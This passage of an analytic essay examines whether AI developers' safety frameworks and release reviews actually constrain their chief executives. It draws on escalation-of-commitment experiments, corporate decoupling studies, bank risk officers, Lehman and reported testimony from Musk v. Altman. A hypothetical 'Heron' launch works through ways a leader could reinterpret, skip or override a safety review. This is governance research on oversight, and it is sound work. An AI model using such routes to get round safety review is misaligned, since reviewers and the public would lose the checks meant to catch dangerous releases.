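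In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people make it harder for themselves to back down. A negotiator can announce a position publicly so that retreating would damage her reputation, or send an agent who has no authority to make concessions. Leaders of an AI company might find it harder to break their own safety rules if researchers would resign, customers would leave, or directors would use powers that the chief executive had given them.

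Schelling's negotiator wants to change what other people do, whereas Ulysses wants to protect himself from his own later wishes. In *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, Elster (2003) called the first strategic precommitment and the second non-strategic. A safety framework can serve both purposes. It may reassure regulators, and it may let a leader decide calmly, months ahead, what she will do when a rival is about to launch. If reassurance was the main purpose, the leader may lose interest in the rule once the regulators are reassured.

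### Heron's launch in numbers

Suppose that an early launch is worth 10 to the chief executive, on a scale that combines money, prestige and trouble, and waiting is worth 0. She expects openly overriding the rule to bring her losses of 15, with 6 from resignations, 4 from angry customers and bad press, and 5 from the board taking away some of her powers. Overriding would leave her 5 worse off than waiting, so she follows the rule.

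But she could call Heron a minor update, which would need no review. She thinks there is a 20% chance that anyone will find out. If someone does, the penalty would be 20, higher than for an open override because she would also have deceived people. The expected penalty is 20% of 20, or 4, which leaves her with a gain of 6, so she reinterprets the rule and launches Heron.

A company could make matters worse by punishing open overrides more heavily without getting better at detecting quiet ones. If she lost only 3 by overriding openly, her net gain would be 7, slightly more than from reinterpretation, so she would choose the open override. Heron would launch either way, but the board would at least know what she had done and might withdraw the model.

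Publication makes reinterpretation riskier. Suppose the company has to publish a list of all its new models, with the reason why each did or did not need a review. If this raises the chance of discovery to 60%, her expected loss rises to 12 and reinterpreting would leave her 2 worse off, so she waits. The chance of discovery has to exceed 50% to deter her. If a vague list raised it only to 40%, she would still gain 2 by reinterpreting.

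With an independent interpreter, the chief executive no longer decides for herself whether Heron is a minor update. If the interpreter would accept her reading one time in ten, and an approved reading carries no penalty, asking is worth 1 to her. She might as well ask, but she will usually have to wait. If she chose a friendly interpreter who would agree eight times in ten, asking would be worth 8. That is more than the 6 she could expect from reinterpreting the rule by herself, because the interpreter's approval would spare her the penalty.

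These safeguards can fail when a competitor is about to release a similar model. Suppose releasing first is now worth 18 to her. Overriding the rule openly would gain her 3, even after the full loss of 15. Publication would reduce her gain from reinterpreting the rule from 14 to 6, which is still enough for her to go ahead. An independent interpreter would probably reject her reinterpretation, and she would then override the rule openly.

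| Situation | Gain from open override | Gain from reinterpretation | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | −5 | +6 | Reinterprets |
| Publication raises the chance of discovery to 60% | −5 | −2 | Waits |
| Independent interpreter agrees one time in ten | −5 | +1 | Asks, and usually waits |
| Rival about to launch | +3 | +14 | Reinterprets |
| Rival about to launch, with publication | +3 | +6 | Reinterprets |

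Rivals can also reduce the penalty for an override. If employees and journalists accept that everyone else is releasing such models, the penalty might fall from 15 to 9, and an override would bring a net gain of 1 even at the original value of 10. OpenAI's clause on reckless rivals could have this effect by giving the company an approved reason to lower its safeguards, although the clause requires a public announcement. But if the rival has already launched, Heron can no longer be first, and an early launch may be worth less.

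These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the example shows that a rule binds only if the loss from getting around it exceeds the benefit for every available way of doing so, even when the benefit is greatest. The loss also has to fall on the person who decides. If the company loses customers but the chief executive gets the credit for an early launch, she may not count the whole 15.

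The example also assumes that she judges the benefits correctly. Psychologists and management researchers have tested whether people judge benefits correctly when a plan they backed starts to go wrong.

### People who put more money into their own mistakes

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to act as a manager with money to invest. Some chose which of a company's two divisions to fund, while others learned that somebody else had already chosen. The students then found out whether the chosen division had done well or badly, and divided a second sum between the two. They gave the most to the chosen division when they had picked it themselves and it had done badly.

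Researchers call this escalation of commitment. One explanation is that people want to justify their earlier choice, and putting more money into it gives them a chance to be proved right. A chief executive who has told investors that Heron will be a triumph has a similar reason to explain away a worrying test.

Other researchers have not always found this effect. In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which people are responsible for a choice that turns out badly, and observed no escalation. Some participants cut funding for the division they had chosen. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek tested 365 people on advertising and product-design decisions and found little evidence of the bias in seven comparisons.

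Direct replications of Staw's result have only partly succeeded. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists a failed attempt from 2021 and one from 2022 with mixed results. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. Being responsible for a bad decision probably makes some people cling to it, but the effect is too unreliable to predict what a particular chief executive will do.

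### Stopping rules and new decision-makers

A company might try to prevent escalation by deciding in advance when it will stop. *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) tested this idea on senior executives, who had to decide whether to keep a failing new product on the market. The researchers tried five decision aids.

Better information did not reduce the bias much, and neither did asking executives to commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own. Committing them to a predetermined rule worked better, and bringing in a new person to decide whether to stop had a marginally larger effect still. None of the aids removed the bias completely.

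*Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports some of the earlier study's numbers. Between 45% and 100% of the managers kept the product, depending on the condition. That range apparently excludes the control group, in which 27 of 41 managers (66%) stopped. The researchers also gave the financial information to 20 academic experts, all of whom chose to stop. Some managers who had written a stopping rule ignored it.

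This is some of the most relevant evidence on safety frameworks, because most of them consist largely of rules that companies write for themselves. In the experiment, managers could break their own rule without anyone punishing them, much as if the penalty for an override in the Heron example were 0. The weak result therefore supports Hobbes about rules that carry no penalty, but it does not show that a rule would fail if breaking it meant losing half the research staff.

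Biyalogorsky and colleagues also ran an experiment to find out why people keep going. About two-thirds of the 142 participants were MBA students, and the rest were mid-level managers. They read about a company that made valves for lorries and was considering spending $2.5 million on machinery for an improved valve. One group decided whether to launch it, and were told that success would put them on the fast track to senior management. The other group gave anonymous opinions to a boss who made the decision.

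Two years later in the story, a production problem that nobody could fix had left the valve with a much smaller market share than expected, and the company would do better by selling the equipment. The researchers excluded 12 people who had rejected the launch or seemed likely to have done so. Of the remaining 130, 68 wanted to keep selling the valve.

People who had made the launch decision were more likely to continue, but responsibility for the launch no longer had a statistically significant effect once the researchers controlled for how promising each person thought the product was. Participants who started out optimistic gave too much weight to their old opinion when they read the new figures. They also came to treat a factor as more important if the news about it was good and less important if it was bad.

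Replacing a decision-maker may not help if the new one is just as optimistic. Suppose Heron's chief executive hands the launch decision to her head of research, who has spent a year telling everyone how good Heron is. He may dismiss a bad test result as readily as she would, even though he did not make the original decision. Biyalogorsky and colleagues recommend giving the decision to someone with no prior beliefs about the project, basing stopping rules on objective data, and asking decision-makers to write down how they might be wrong.

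Optimism also makes a penalty for breaking a rule less effective. If an early launch is worth 10 and overriding the rule carries a penalty of 15, a clear-headed chief executive will not override it. But one whose enthusiasm makes the launch seem worth 16 will expect to gain 1 from the override, so the penalty will not stop her.

### Results that just miss the limit

A stopping rule can even encourage people to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave 128 MBA students a version of the valve case. Half learned that the valve had to win at least 25% of the market. Its share then fell to 23.75%, just below the limit.

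Among the students who had this rule, 72.6% continued with the valve, compared with 50.8% of those without it. The effect was clearest among students who had not been responsible for the launch. With the rule, 68.8% of them continued, compared with 35.5% without it. For those who had been responsible, the difference was smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

Liang argues that people without the limit compared the valve's sales with the company's original hopes and saw a failure, while the limit gave people an easier goal, which the product missed by only 1.25 percentage points. In a second experiment, with a limit of 10% and a result of 9.5%, the rule again made people who were new to the project more likely to continue (56% with the rule, 25% without it).

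Suppose Heron's safeguards have to block 95% of dangerous requests, and they block 94%. The reviewers may discuss how to gain the last percentage point, or whether the test was unfair, instead of whether 94% is safe. Companies are quite likely to face such cases, because engineers who know the limit will work on the model until it is close to it.

Liang's result concerns cases that only just fall short, so it is consistent with the finding that predetermined rules help. It suggests that bringing in a new decision-maker and giving her a numerical limit may work less well than doing either alone. When a model narrowly misses, somebody other than the person who wants to continue should probably decide what happens.

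There is also evidence that the original decision-maker can do better than a replacement. In *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017) presented the first decision as a real option, an investment that buys the chance to continue later if things go well. People who had seen the project this way regarded bad news about a key event as worse and more important. They escalated their commitment less, so it was better to keep them in charge.

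An AI company could copy this by approving Heron's training as a trial and naming in advance the test that will determine whether it continues. The chief executive might then see a bad result as the information the trial was meant to provide. If she had already promised customers a launch date, the company would have treated Heron as a commitment from the beginning, and the method would presumably be much less effective.

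### From product managers to chief executives

Students and managers seem to respond to these problems similarly. When Biyalogorsky and colleagues repeated the control condition from the 1997 study, 12 of their 20 participants (60%) stopped, not significantly different from the 66% of senior executives who stopped in the original. Liang cites a review that found no difference in escalation between undergraduates, graduate students and working professionals. In a working organisation, Dunegan and co-authors tested the idea of separating the first decision from later ones and found conditional support for it.

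A release gate differs from these experiments in the seniority of the person deciding and in how hard it is to identify the right decision. In the valve case, stopping was clearly better because the company could compare a forecast with a guaranteed sale price. No such figure exists for Heron. Reviewers may disagree in good faith about what a test means, and a chief executive who rejects their advice may turn out to be right. Researchers studying AI companies therefore cannot count every decision to continue as a mistake, the way they could in the laboratory.

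Who bears the loss matters even more. A manager who keeps selling a bad valve wastes her own company's money, so better judgement would lead her to stop. But an unsafe model may make money for the developer while harming other people. A clear-headed chief executive might still launch it, and so might a new decision-maker who had no attachment to Heron but had the same shares and investors. The experiments address bad judgement and provide little evidence about leaders whose interests conflict with the public's.

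People in the experiments also had less power, and less to lose, than a real chief executive. Liang's students could ignore the 25% limit, but they could not change it to 20%, replace the analyst who wrote the report or call the valve a minor update. They also did not risk resignations or a lawsuit. A real leader's greater power makes it easier to override reviewers, while the greater risk discourages it, so the experiments' percentages can't be used to estimate how often a real leader would do so. Field studies of companies that adopt policies mainly for appearance are closer to a real leader's situation, but they have less control over other causes.

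The timing also differs. Participants usually decided whether to continue with a product that was already on the market and had failed. That is closer to deciding whether to withdraw Heron after launch, or to continue a training run after a bad test, than to deciding whether to release it in the first place. But even before release, the company may have spent heavily on training and announced a date, which gives its leaders a past decision to defend.

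Managers who write their own stopping rule often fail to follow it when nobody else enforces it, and this finding seems the most likely to carry over to AI developers. A developer that wants its framework to do better could let someone outside the project set the limit and decide whether Heron has met it. That person would need access to the evidence, since formal authority to say no is of little use to someone who must rely on the chief executive's account of the tests.

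## Studies of how leaders in other firms adopt controls

In the 1980s, investors complained that the chief executives of large American companies were running them for their own benefit. Many companies responded by announcing policies to restrain their leaders, but a good number never carried out those policies. Because the companies published information about pay and share purchases, researchers could compare the announcements with what the companies then did. AI developers' release gates leave much less of a public record, so these older studies are some of the best evidence on how leaders treat controls on themselves.

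### A policy on paper and in use

People can drift away from a written procedure without meaning to. *Reconceptualizing Organizational Routines as a Source of Flexibility and Change* (Feldman and Pentland, 2003) distinguishes people's general idea of a routine from what particular people do on a particular day. Suppose everyone at Heron's developer understands that reviewers get the test results a week before a launch meeting. One busy month, the results arrive the night before and the meeting goes ahead anyway. If nobody complains, the next team may think that one night is normal. The written procedure hasn't changed, but reviewers have six fewer days to find problems. Practice can also become stricter, as when a new reviewer starts asking hard questions in a meeting that used to be a formality.

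Decoupling, in which an organisation formally adopts a policy but does not follow it in practice, is a more stable gap. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) credits the idea to the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, who proposed it in 1977 after studying schools. The schools adopted standards and procedures that governments and communities wanted, while teaching carried on largely unaffected. Decoupling lets an organisation win outsiders' approval without the disruption of following the policy. The paper also cites a case study of a small liberal arts college, where an affirmative action officer issued policies that met the legal requirements while keeping personal discretion over actual hiring and promotion.

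When organisations adopt policies without carrying them out, known as decoupling, institutional theorists had mostly explained it by its usefulness to the organisation. Westphal and Zajac argued that decoupling also serves the people in charge, because it leaves their power intact.

If they are right, we should expect leaders to adopt controls selectively, taking up those that govern their subordinates or reassure outsiders while leaving their own decisions free. A chief executive might require two signatures on every engineer's purchases and publish a long safety framework, yet still be able to launch Heron without anyone else's approval. To demonstrate selective adoption, a researcher would have to show that the same leaders use controls on other people and neglect controls on themselves. Each of the studies below covers only part of this.

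### Incentive plans that granted nothing

A long-term incentive plan pays a chief executive in shares or cash if the company meets profit targets over three to six years. It is a control on the chief executive herself because it puts some of her pay at risk. But after the company adopts a plan, her pay does not change until the company grants her an award under it.

Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, studied 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades. A substantial number were likely to adopt a long-term incentive plan for their chief executive and then use it very little or not at all. This was especially common in companies with powerful chief executives and companies that had been performing poorly. Early adopters were more likely to use the plans to align the chief executive's interests with those of shareholders, while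 later adopters may have wanted mainly to look legitimate.

A poorly performing company is under the most pressure to show investors that it has changed, and its chief executive has the most to lose if her pay depends on results. Announcing a plan to tie her pay to results, but not using it, reassures investors and protects her pay. If safety frameworks follow the same pattern, a framework that a company announces just after a scandal deserves more suspicion than one it adopted when it was under little pressure.

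A later study by Westphal and Zajac, *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (1998), counted the unused plans more closely. Among 408 companies, it found 197 new incentive plans between 1985 and 1991. In 102 cases (52%), the company announced no grants. Every company that made grants during the period did so when it adopted the plan, so the others were not just slow to start. The grants that companies did make averaged 26% of the chief executive's total pay and ranged from 2% to 93%.

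Investors responded about as well to unused plans as to those that companies used. Westphal and Zajac measured how much each company's share price rose, beyond what market movements predicted, on the day it mailed the announcement to shareholders and the day before. The average gain was 2.13% for companies that made no grants and 1.85% for those that did. Both groups were still ahead a year later.

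The wording of the announcement made a larger difference. About half the companies explained that the plan would tie the chief executive's interests to those of shareholders. Among companies that made no grants, those that gave this explanation gained 2.83%, and the others gained 1.37%. Yet the authors' earlier research had found no difference between plans with this explanation and plans without it.

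Companies usually announced a plan and its first grants in the same document, so a careful investor could have noticed when the grants were missing. But she would not have known that a plan without immediate grants would probably never lead to any. Someone who reads that Heron's developer has created a safety committee is in a similar position. She can see that the announcement mentions no completed reviews, but she cannot tell whether the committee is new or idle.

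Companies with unused plans also made fewer reforms of other kinds. Investors at the time wanted companies to stop having one person as both chief executive and board chair, since the chair is supposed to oversee the chief executive. Based on the coefficients Westphal and Zajac report, the odds that a company would separate the two jobs in a given year were about 56% lower if it had adopted an unused incentive plan in the previous three years than if it had adopted no plan. Companies with unused plans were also less likely to increase the proportion of outsiders on their boards.

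The authors concluded that a symbolic control can take the place of a real one because it satisfies the people who were asking for change. Another explanation is that a chief executive strong enough to avoid grants could also block changes to the board. The result held when the authors controlled for the board's existing power, but their measure was necessarily rough, so powerful chief executives doing both things could still explain some of the relationship. Under either explanation, an investor who stopped pushing for reform because the company had adopted a plan was wrong to do so in about half of cases.

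### Buybacks that companies announced and did not make

The 2001 study was about a different promise, the share repurchase plan, or buyback, in which a company's board approves the purchase of up to a set number of the company's own shares. Investors like buybacks partly because they return cash that managers might otherwise spend on perks or unwise acquisitions. But a plan doesn't specify when the company will buy the shares, and the company can end up buying very few or none.

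Westphal and Zajac studied share buyback plans at 412 large and medium-sized US companies from 1985 to 1991. Buybacks had suddenly become popular, and these companies adopted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. In each year after adopting a plan, companies bought an average of 9% of the shares available for purchase under it. Under their earlier plans, they had bought an average of about 43% of the shares.

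To measure the chief executive's power over the board, the authors combined four facts into one index. A chief executive scored higher:

- the longer she had served compared with the average director;
- the more of the directors had joined the board after she took office;
- if she also chaired the board;
- the less stock the directors owned.

They then estimated how the index related to purchases the following year, allowing for the company's size, cash, debt, performance, industry and several other factors. They also corrected for the possibility that companies with certain kinds of chief executive were more likely to adopt a plan.

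Companies with more powerful chief executives carried out less of their buybacks, as the authors had predicted, but the effect was small. An increase of one point on the index, roughly the difference between an average chief executive and a fairly powerful one, was associated with purchases about 0.4 percentage points lower per year. If the typical company bought 9% of the available shares, one with a fairly powerful chief executive would have bought about 8.6%. This is good evidence that power matters, but it would not have helped an investor much in predicting whether a particular company would carry out the buyback it had announced.

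The chief executive's power had a larger effect when the company's directors also sat on the boards of companies that had left buybacks unfinished. When the unfinished portion at those other companies was one standard deviation above average, the effect roughly doubled, to about 0.8 percentage points. Companies also bought fewer shares under their buyback plans if they had left their own incentive plans unused, or if their directors had seen other companies do so.

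Companies in which pension funds, banks and similar institutions held more of the stock bought back fewer of the shares they had said they would, although this result weakened in the fullest model. Westphal and Zajac suggest that such investors find it hard to sell their large holdings and care about formal signs of good governance, which may make them easier to satisfy with symbolic measures.

A company might have an innocent reason for not completing a buyback, such as needing the cash for an unexpected research project, a price war or a lawsuit. The study argues that such surprises should hit companies with strong and weak chief executives alike, so they cannot easily explain the pattern. That seems right for events that really are surprises, but it means the study identifies a tendency across hundreds of companies and cannot show which individual buybacks were insincere. A buyback plan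 is also closer to a permission than a promise, so a company that buys nothing has usually broken no rule.

### Which controls start-ups choose

Incentive plans and buybacks restrain leaders themselves. Research on young companies covers the other part of selective adoption, the controls that leaders install to run the business. Davila and Foster (2007), in *Management control systems in early-stage startup companies*, studied 78 start-ups and recorded when each adopted any of 46 control systems. These fell into eight categories. Finance and human resources each had one category for planning and another for evaluation, and the remaining four were partnerships, sales and marketing, strategic planning, and product development.

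Financial planning, which includes budgets, was the most widely adopted category at an early stage, followed by human resource planning and strategic planning. Financial evaluation usually came later. This order partly fits selective adoption, because a plan helps a founder direct other people, while an evaluation may show that her plan was bad. A more mundane explanation is that a company with hardly any sales does not yet have much to evaluate.

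Start-ups adopted systems faster if they had more employees, venture capital or operations abroad. A related paper on the same number of start-ups, Davila and Foster's *Management accounting systems adoption decisions* (2005), found that top management's style helped explain which companies adopted budgets and other accounting systems. Company size also helped explain adoption, as did agency costs, the losses that arise when a company's managers have different interests from its owners. IESE Insight's *Manager´s background improves control system performance*, a summary of research on product development, reports that companies adopt controls earlier when the controls fit a manager's own background. A founder who used to run a laboratory might therefore adopt safety reviews more readily than one who used to sell software.

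Companies that installed controls early also grew faster. Controls may help a company grow, but a growing company also needs more controls because the founder can no longer watch everybody. The 2007 study found effects in both directions. Foster was more cautious about the growth result in an interview with Rigoglioso (2005) for Stanford's business school, saying that he and Davila could not prove whether the controls or the growth came first.

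Chief executives who had adopted fewer control systems had shorter tenures. Davila and Foster took this as consistent with the idea that entrepreneurs are good at starting companies and managers are good at running larger ones. If boards replace founders who will not install controls, founders have a personal reason to install them. But the same underlying problem may cause a struggling company to lose its chief executive and neglect its budgets, and chief executives who leave early have less time to adopt systems.

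None of the eight categories covers limits on what the chief executive may decide. A budget might stop a junior manager from overspending, but the founder who approved it can still change it. Leaders in these companies clearly adopted controls they found useful, which makes it harder to attribute the unused incentive plans to a general dislike of bureaucracy among executives. However, the start-ups and the large corporations had different leaders, and nobody in these studies observed the same chief executive enforcing a budget on her staff while neglecting the limits on herself.

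### Two studies of risk officers

A bank's chief risk officer does a similar job to an AI company's head of safety. She is supposed to warn people, usually her seniors, against profitable activities that could end in disaster. Two well-known studies of American banks appear to disagree about whether chief risk officers reduce risk.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored banks on how strong and independent their risk management was. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive whose pay was high relative to the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk (the risk of rare but very large losses) and fewer bad loans during it.

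In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) found that banks that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the newer, riskier derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as whether a borrower repays. They argued that other managers and traders may worry less about risk once somebody else is responsible for it.

Much of the disagreement may come from what the researchers measured. Suppose two banks each appoint a chief risk officer, but one officer earns nearly as much as the chief executive and can stop a trade, while the other only writes a monthly report. A study that records only whether a bank has a chief risk officer would treat the two banks as the same, but the first would score much higher on Ellul and Yerramilli's index. If most banks were like the second, appointing an officer could be associated with more risk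 on average even though strong officers reduced it.

The two studies also measured different kinds of risk. A bank might hold more derivatives and still be less likely to suffer a ruinous loss if it used some of them as insurance or lent cautiously.

Risk officers may have caused neither result. A bank that intends to expand into derivatives has a good reason to hire someone who understands them. A cautious board may give its risk officer more authority, but it would have refused bad loans anyway. Researchers can allow for some of these differences between banks, but they cannot assign risk officers to banks at random.

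The licence to relax could make a weak safety team at an AI developer worse than none. If Heron's engineers assume that the reviewers will catch any problem, and the reviewers have two days and no power to delay, fewer people may be looking for problems than before the company hired reviewers. The evidence for this effect comes from one industry and one kind of decision, so it is a reason to find out how much authority a safety team has, not to abolish the team.

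### Lehman's limits

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, had risk officers and detailed risk limits when it collapsed in September 2008. The bankruptcy court appointed a lawyer, Anton Valukas, to investigate, and released his report in March 2010.

Valukas found that Lehman exceeded its limits on how much it could commit to commercial property and to takeover loans, including its limits on the size of a single deal. It also repeatedly raised its overall limit, which it called its risk appetite, as its risks grew. For part of 2007, it left some of its largest exposures out of the figure it compared with that limit. Senior managers made the main decisions.

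Lehman's managers therefore used three of the four ways Heron's chief executive could get past her reviewers. They overrode some limits, rewrote another, and in effect reinterpreted what the limit covered by leaving out large exposures. They did not need to skip the process, because the bank put its growth plans ahead of the limits whenever the two conflicted.

The examiner treated Lehman's risk limits as internal guides that management had discretion to exceed. Lehman had set the limits for itself, so exceeding one did not in itself breach a legal duty. He asked whether the managers' decisions fell within the business judgement rule, under which American courts generally decline to second-guess decisions that a company's leaders make in good faith and on reasonable information. He concluded that the risk decisions, however badly they turned out, did not support a credible legal claim against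 the managers. He did find credible claims over how Lehman had presented its debts to investors. His conclusions were not a court judgment.

Lehman's leaders had made the rule and could release themselves from it, as Hobbes argued a sovereign could. An AI company's leaders could expect similar treatment if their framework were purely internal. A published framework is different because investors, customers and regulators may rely on it. A company that says it follows a limit while exceeding it may be in more trouble for the statement than for exceeding the limit.

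### How far the findings apply to AI developers

Companies that announced an incentive plan were received about equally well whether or not they used it. Likewise, an AI developer's safety framework is no evidence that its release gates work. Better evidence would be a record of when reviewers received the test results, when they gave their verdict and when the developer released the model.

The 52% figure for unused incentive plans should not be applied to safety evaluations, because it describes one policy in one decade. A pay plan is also much easier to leave unused than a safety evaluation, which needs staff and equipment and produces results that employees see. Employees at Heron's developer would soon notice if nobody tested a model, but they might take longer to notice that the tests never changed a decision.

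It is hard to say whether later adopters of safety frameworks are less serious than early ones. Anthropic, an early adopter, had the highest score in the SaferAI comparison, and some companies that adopted frameworks later have no condition for halting a release. This resembles the pattern Westphal and Zajac found in incentive plans, but their finding concerned what companies did, not what they wrote down. Anthropic has also since dropped its commitment to pause, so early adoption has not guaranteed that a company keeps its strictest rules.

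The link between a chief executive's power and unkept promises probably applies to AI companies too, because a leader who chose most of her directors has less to fear from them in any industry. But the measured effect on buybacks was too small to conclude that a safety framework is empty merely because the founder is powerful, or sound merely because the board is independent.

One part of the power index may be backwards for AI companies. Westphal and Zajac counted directors' shareholdings as a check on the chief executive, because directors who own stock want the company to return cash to shareholders. In a dispute over Heron, directors with a lot of stock might want the launch more than the chief executive does. This is the kind of reason Anthropic's trustees hold no equity. An index for AI companies would have to measure directors' independence from investors as well as from the chief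 executive.

Formal reforms of the board can also backfire. Westphal and Zajac mention earlier research by Westphal on companies that made their boards more independent, for example by separating the jobs of chief executive and chair. The chief executives responded with political manoeuvres that reduced the board's overall influence over decisions. Something similar might happen at a company that gave its safety committee a veto, if the chief executive then worked harder to win over the committee's members.

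The bank studies apply less directly to AI developers. A risk officer can warn even a selfish chief executive that a trade may ruin the bank, but the harm from an unsafe model may fall mainly on outsiders, unlike the losses in the valve experiments. Strong risk officers could therefore do less good at an AI developer than at a bank, unless lawsuits, customers or regulators make the company pay for that harm.

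Most of the companies in these studies were large American corporations under pressure from shareholders in the 1980s. Investors may have become harder to fool since then, although Westphal and Zajac report that in separate research they found no sign that investors gave less weight to buyback announcements as evidence grew that some buybacks were never carried out.

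## Sworn testimony and court filings about leaders and safety reviews

In the spring of 2026, former executives and directors of OpenAI testified about how Sam Altman, its chief executive, had treated the company's safety reviews and its board. The testimony was for *Musk v. Altman*, a civil trial in Oakland, California. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, its president, had betrayed OpenAI's charitable purpose and enriched themselves.

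The studies of incentive plans and buybacks could show what hundreds of companies did, but not what any leader said to a colleague before a decision. The trial produced evidence of such conversations at one company. However, lawyers chose most of that evidence to win a case about something else, and the court never decided whether it was true.

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) conducted the reviews, which assessed OpenAI's models before release in 2022 and 2023. The DSB was separate from the board of directors, which oversaw Altman and could dismiss him.

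### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI's models were supposed to go through the DSB before anyone deployed them. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports Rosie Campbell's testimony that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before the DSB had evaluated the model. Until she left OpenAI in 2024, Campbell worked on a team that studied the risks of very advanced AI.

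Campbell did not think this model posed a huge risk. She objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", and she wanted to know that people were following the process reliably.

Altman did not tell the directors that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without approval, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, an unsworn account of his dismissal. The directors evidently found out, because TechCrunch lists the episode among the red flags that led them to fire him in 2023.

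The India release is a clear example of a skipped review, but it is less clear that a leader bypassed the process, because Campbell's reported testimony does not establish that Altman ordered the release or knew about it in advance. If he did know, he let a partner do what OpenAI's own staff were not supposed to do. Otherwise, the DSB had a different weakness, because a company with its own copy of the model could release it without asking.

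Suppose a cloud company has a copy of Heron and adds it to a search engine in one country on Monday, three days before the review. The chief executive of Heron's developer may be as surprised as her reviewers, but her response on Tuesday would show how seriously she takes the process. She could ask the cloud company to withdraw Heron until the reviewers have finished, and she could tell her directors. The unsworn account is unfavourable to Altman at least on whether he told his directors.

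Microsoft or OpenAI might also have argued that a limited test in one country was not a release and needed no review. In that case, they would have been reinterpreting the rule. The argument would be reasonable for a trial with a few employees, but much weaker once members of the public were using the model.

A company needs a safety review to find out whether a model is dangerous, and staff who have seen a partner skip one review without consequences may expect the same next time. These points weaken a possible objection to Campbell, that a company which skips a review for a fairly harmless model might still be careful with a dangerous one.

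*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* alleges that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. If this is accurate, the directors had no reason to intervene, whatever formal powers they had, because they believed all three enhancements had been approved.

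### The exemption that the lawyers had not given

Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer until 2024, described a different way around the DSB in her deposition, an interview under oath before the trial. The court played a recording of it on 6 May. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, he had been telling the truth, she said "No," according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

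Murati checked with Jason Kwon, then OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the DSB. *The New Yorker* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

Murati knew first-hand what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but not what Altman believed when he spoke to her. He might have misunderstood Kwon or relied on a conversation with another lawyer. She called the difference between the two accounts "misalignment", though press reports often said that she had accused Altman of lying. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Dupré, 2026) instead says that Altman told her "incorrectly" that the lawyers had cleared the model. A false statement can endanger a review even if the speaker believes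 it.

The best argument that the DSB was binding is that Murati held the review even though Altman had told her it was unnecessary. Peters does not report that Altman tried to stop her. Altman also seems to have given the rule some weight, since by Murati's account he cited a legal exemption rather than telling her to ignore the DSB.

But the review took place because Murati doubted what her boss had told her and was senior enough to act on it. She managed OpenAI's research, product and safety teams, according to Eastern Eye's *Mira Murati claims Sam Altman fostered rivalry among OpenAI executives*, and could ask the general counsel directly. A junior manager might have taken the chief executive's word or worried about seeming to call him a liar. If so, the model would have gone without a review, and the manager would have believed she was following the rules.

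The episode also shows only that a model reached the DSB, not that the DSB said no or that Altman would have accepted that answer, which would be the hardest test of the process. If he was merely mistaken about the legal advice, he may not have minded the review at all, and then there was no conflict between him and the process.

Heron's developer could require the lawyers to send such exemptions to the reviewers in writing. The chief executive could still be wrong about what the lawyers thought, but the reviewers would know that they had received no exemption, so a false claim would be easier to detect without relying on a colleague's suspicion.

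The public knows about this exemption because someone checked it. Any other executive who received a similar assurance and believed it would have had nothing to tell a court. There may have been no other cases, but we can't tell from the one that was discovered.

### What Musk's lawyers claimed about the same model

Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, made a more damaging claim in court, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. He contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others it did not need one. Molo put this to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School hired by Musk's side as an expert on nonprofits. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

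If *The New Yorker* identified the model correctly, the first part of Molo's claim conflicts with Murati's testimony that she sent the model to the DSB. The second part agrees with her account. Schizer did not know what had happened, and his job was to assume that Molo would prove certain facts and say what they would mean. His answer is an opinion about how boards should behave, and is not evidence that GPT-4 Turbo missed its review.

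His more general point holds despite this problem. "What matters is the process issue," he testified, according to TechCrunch. A board that tolerates false statements about reviews will not know which reviews have happened, so it cannot rely on them when a dangerous model comes along.

### Why the directors dismissed Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors used the most powerful check on the company's leadership by firing Altman, saying publicly that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned as chief executive five days later.

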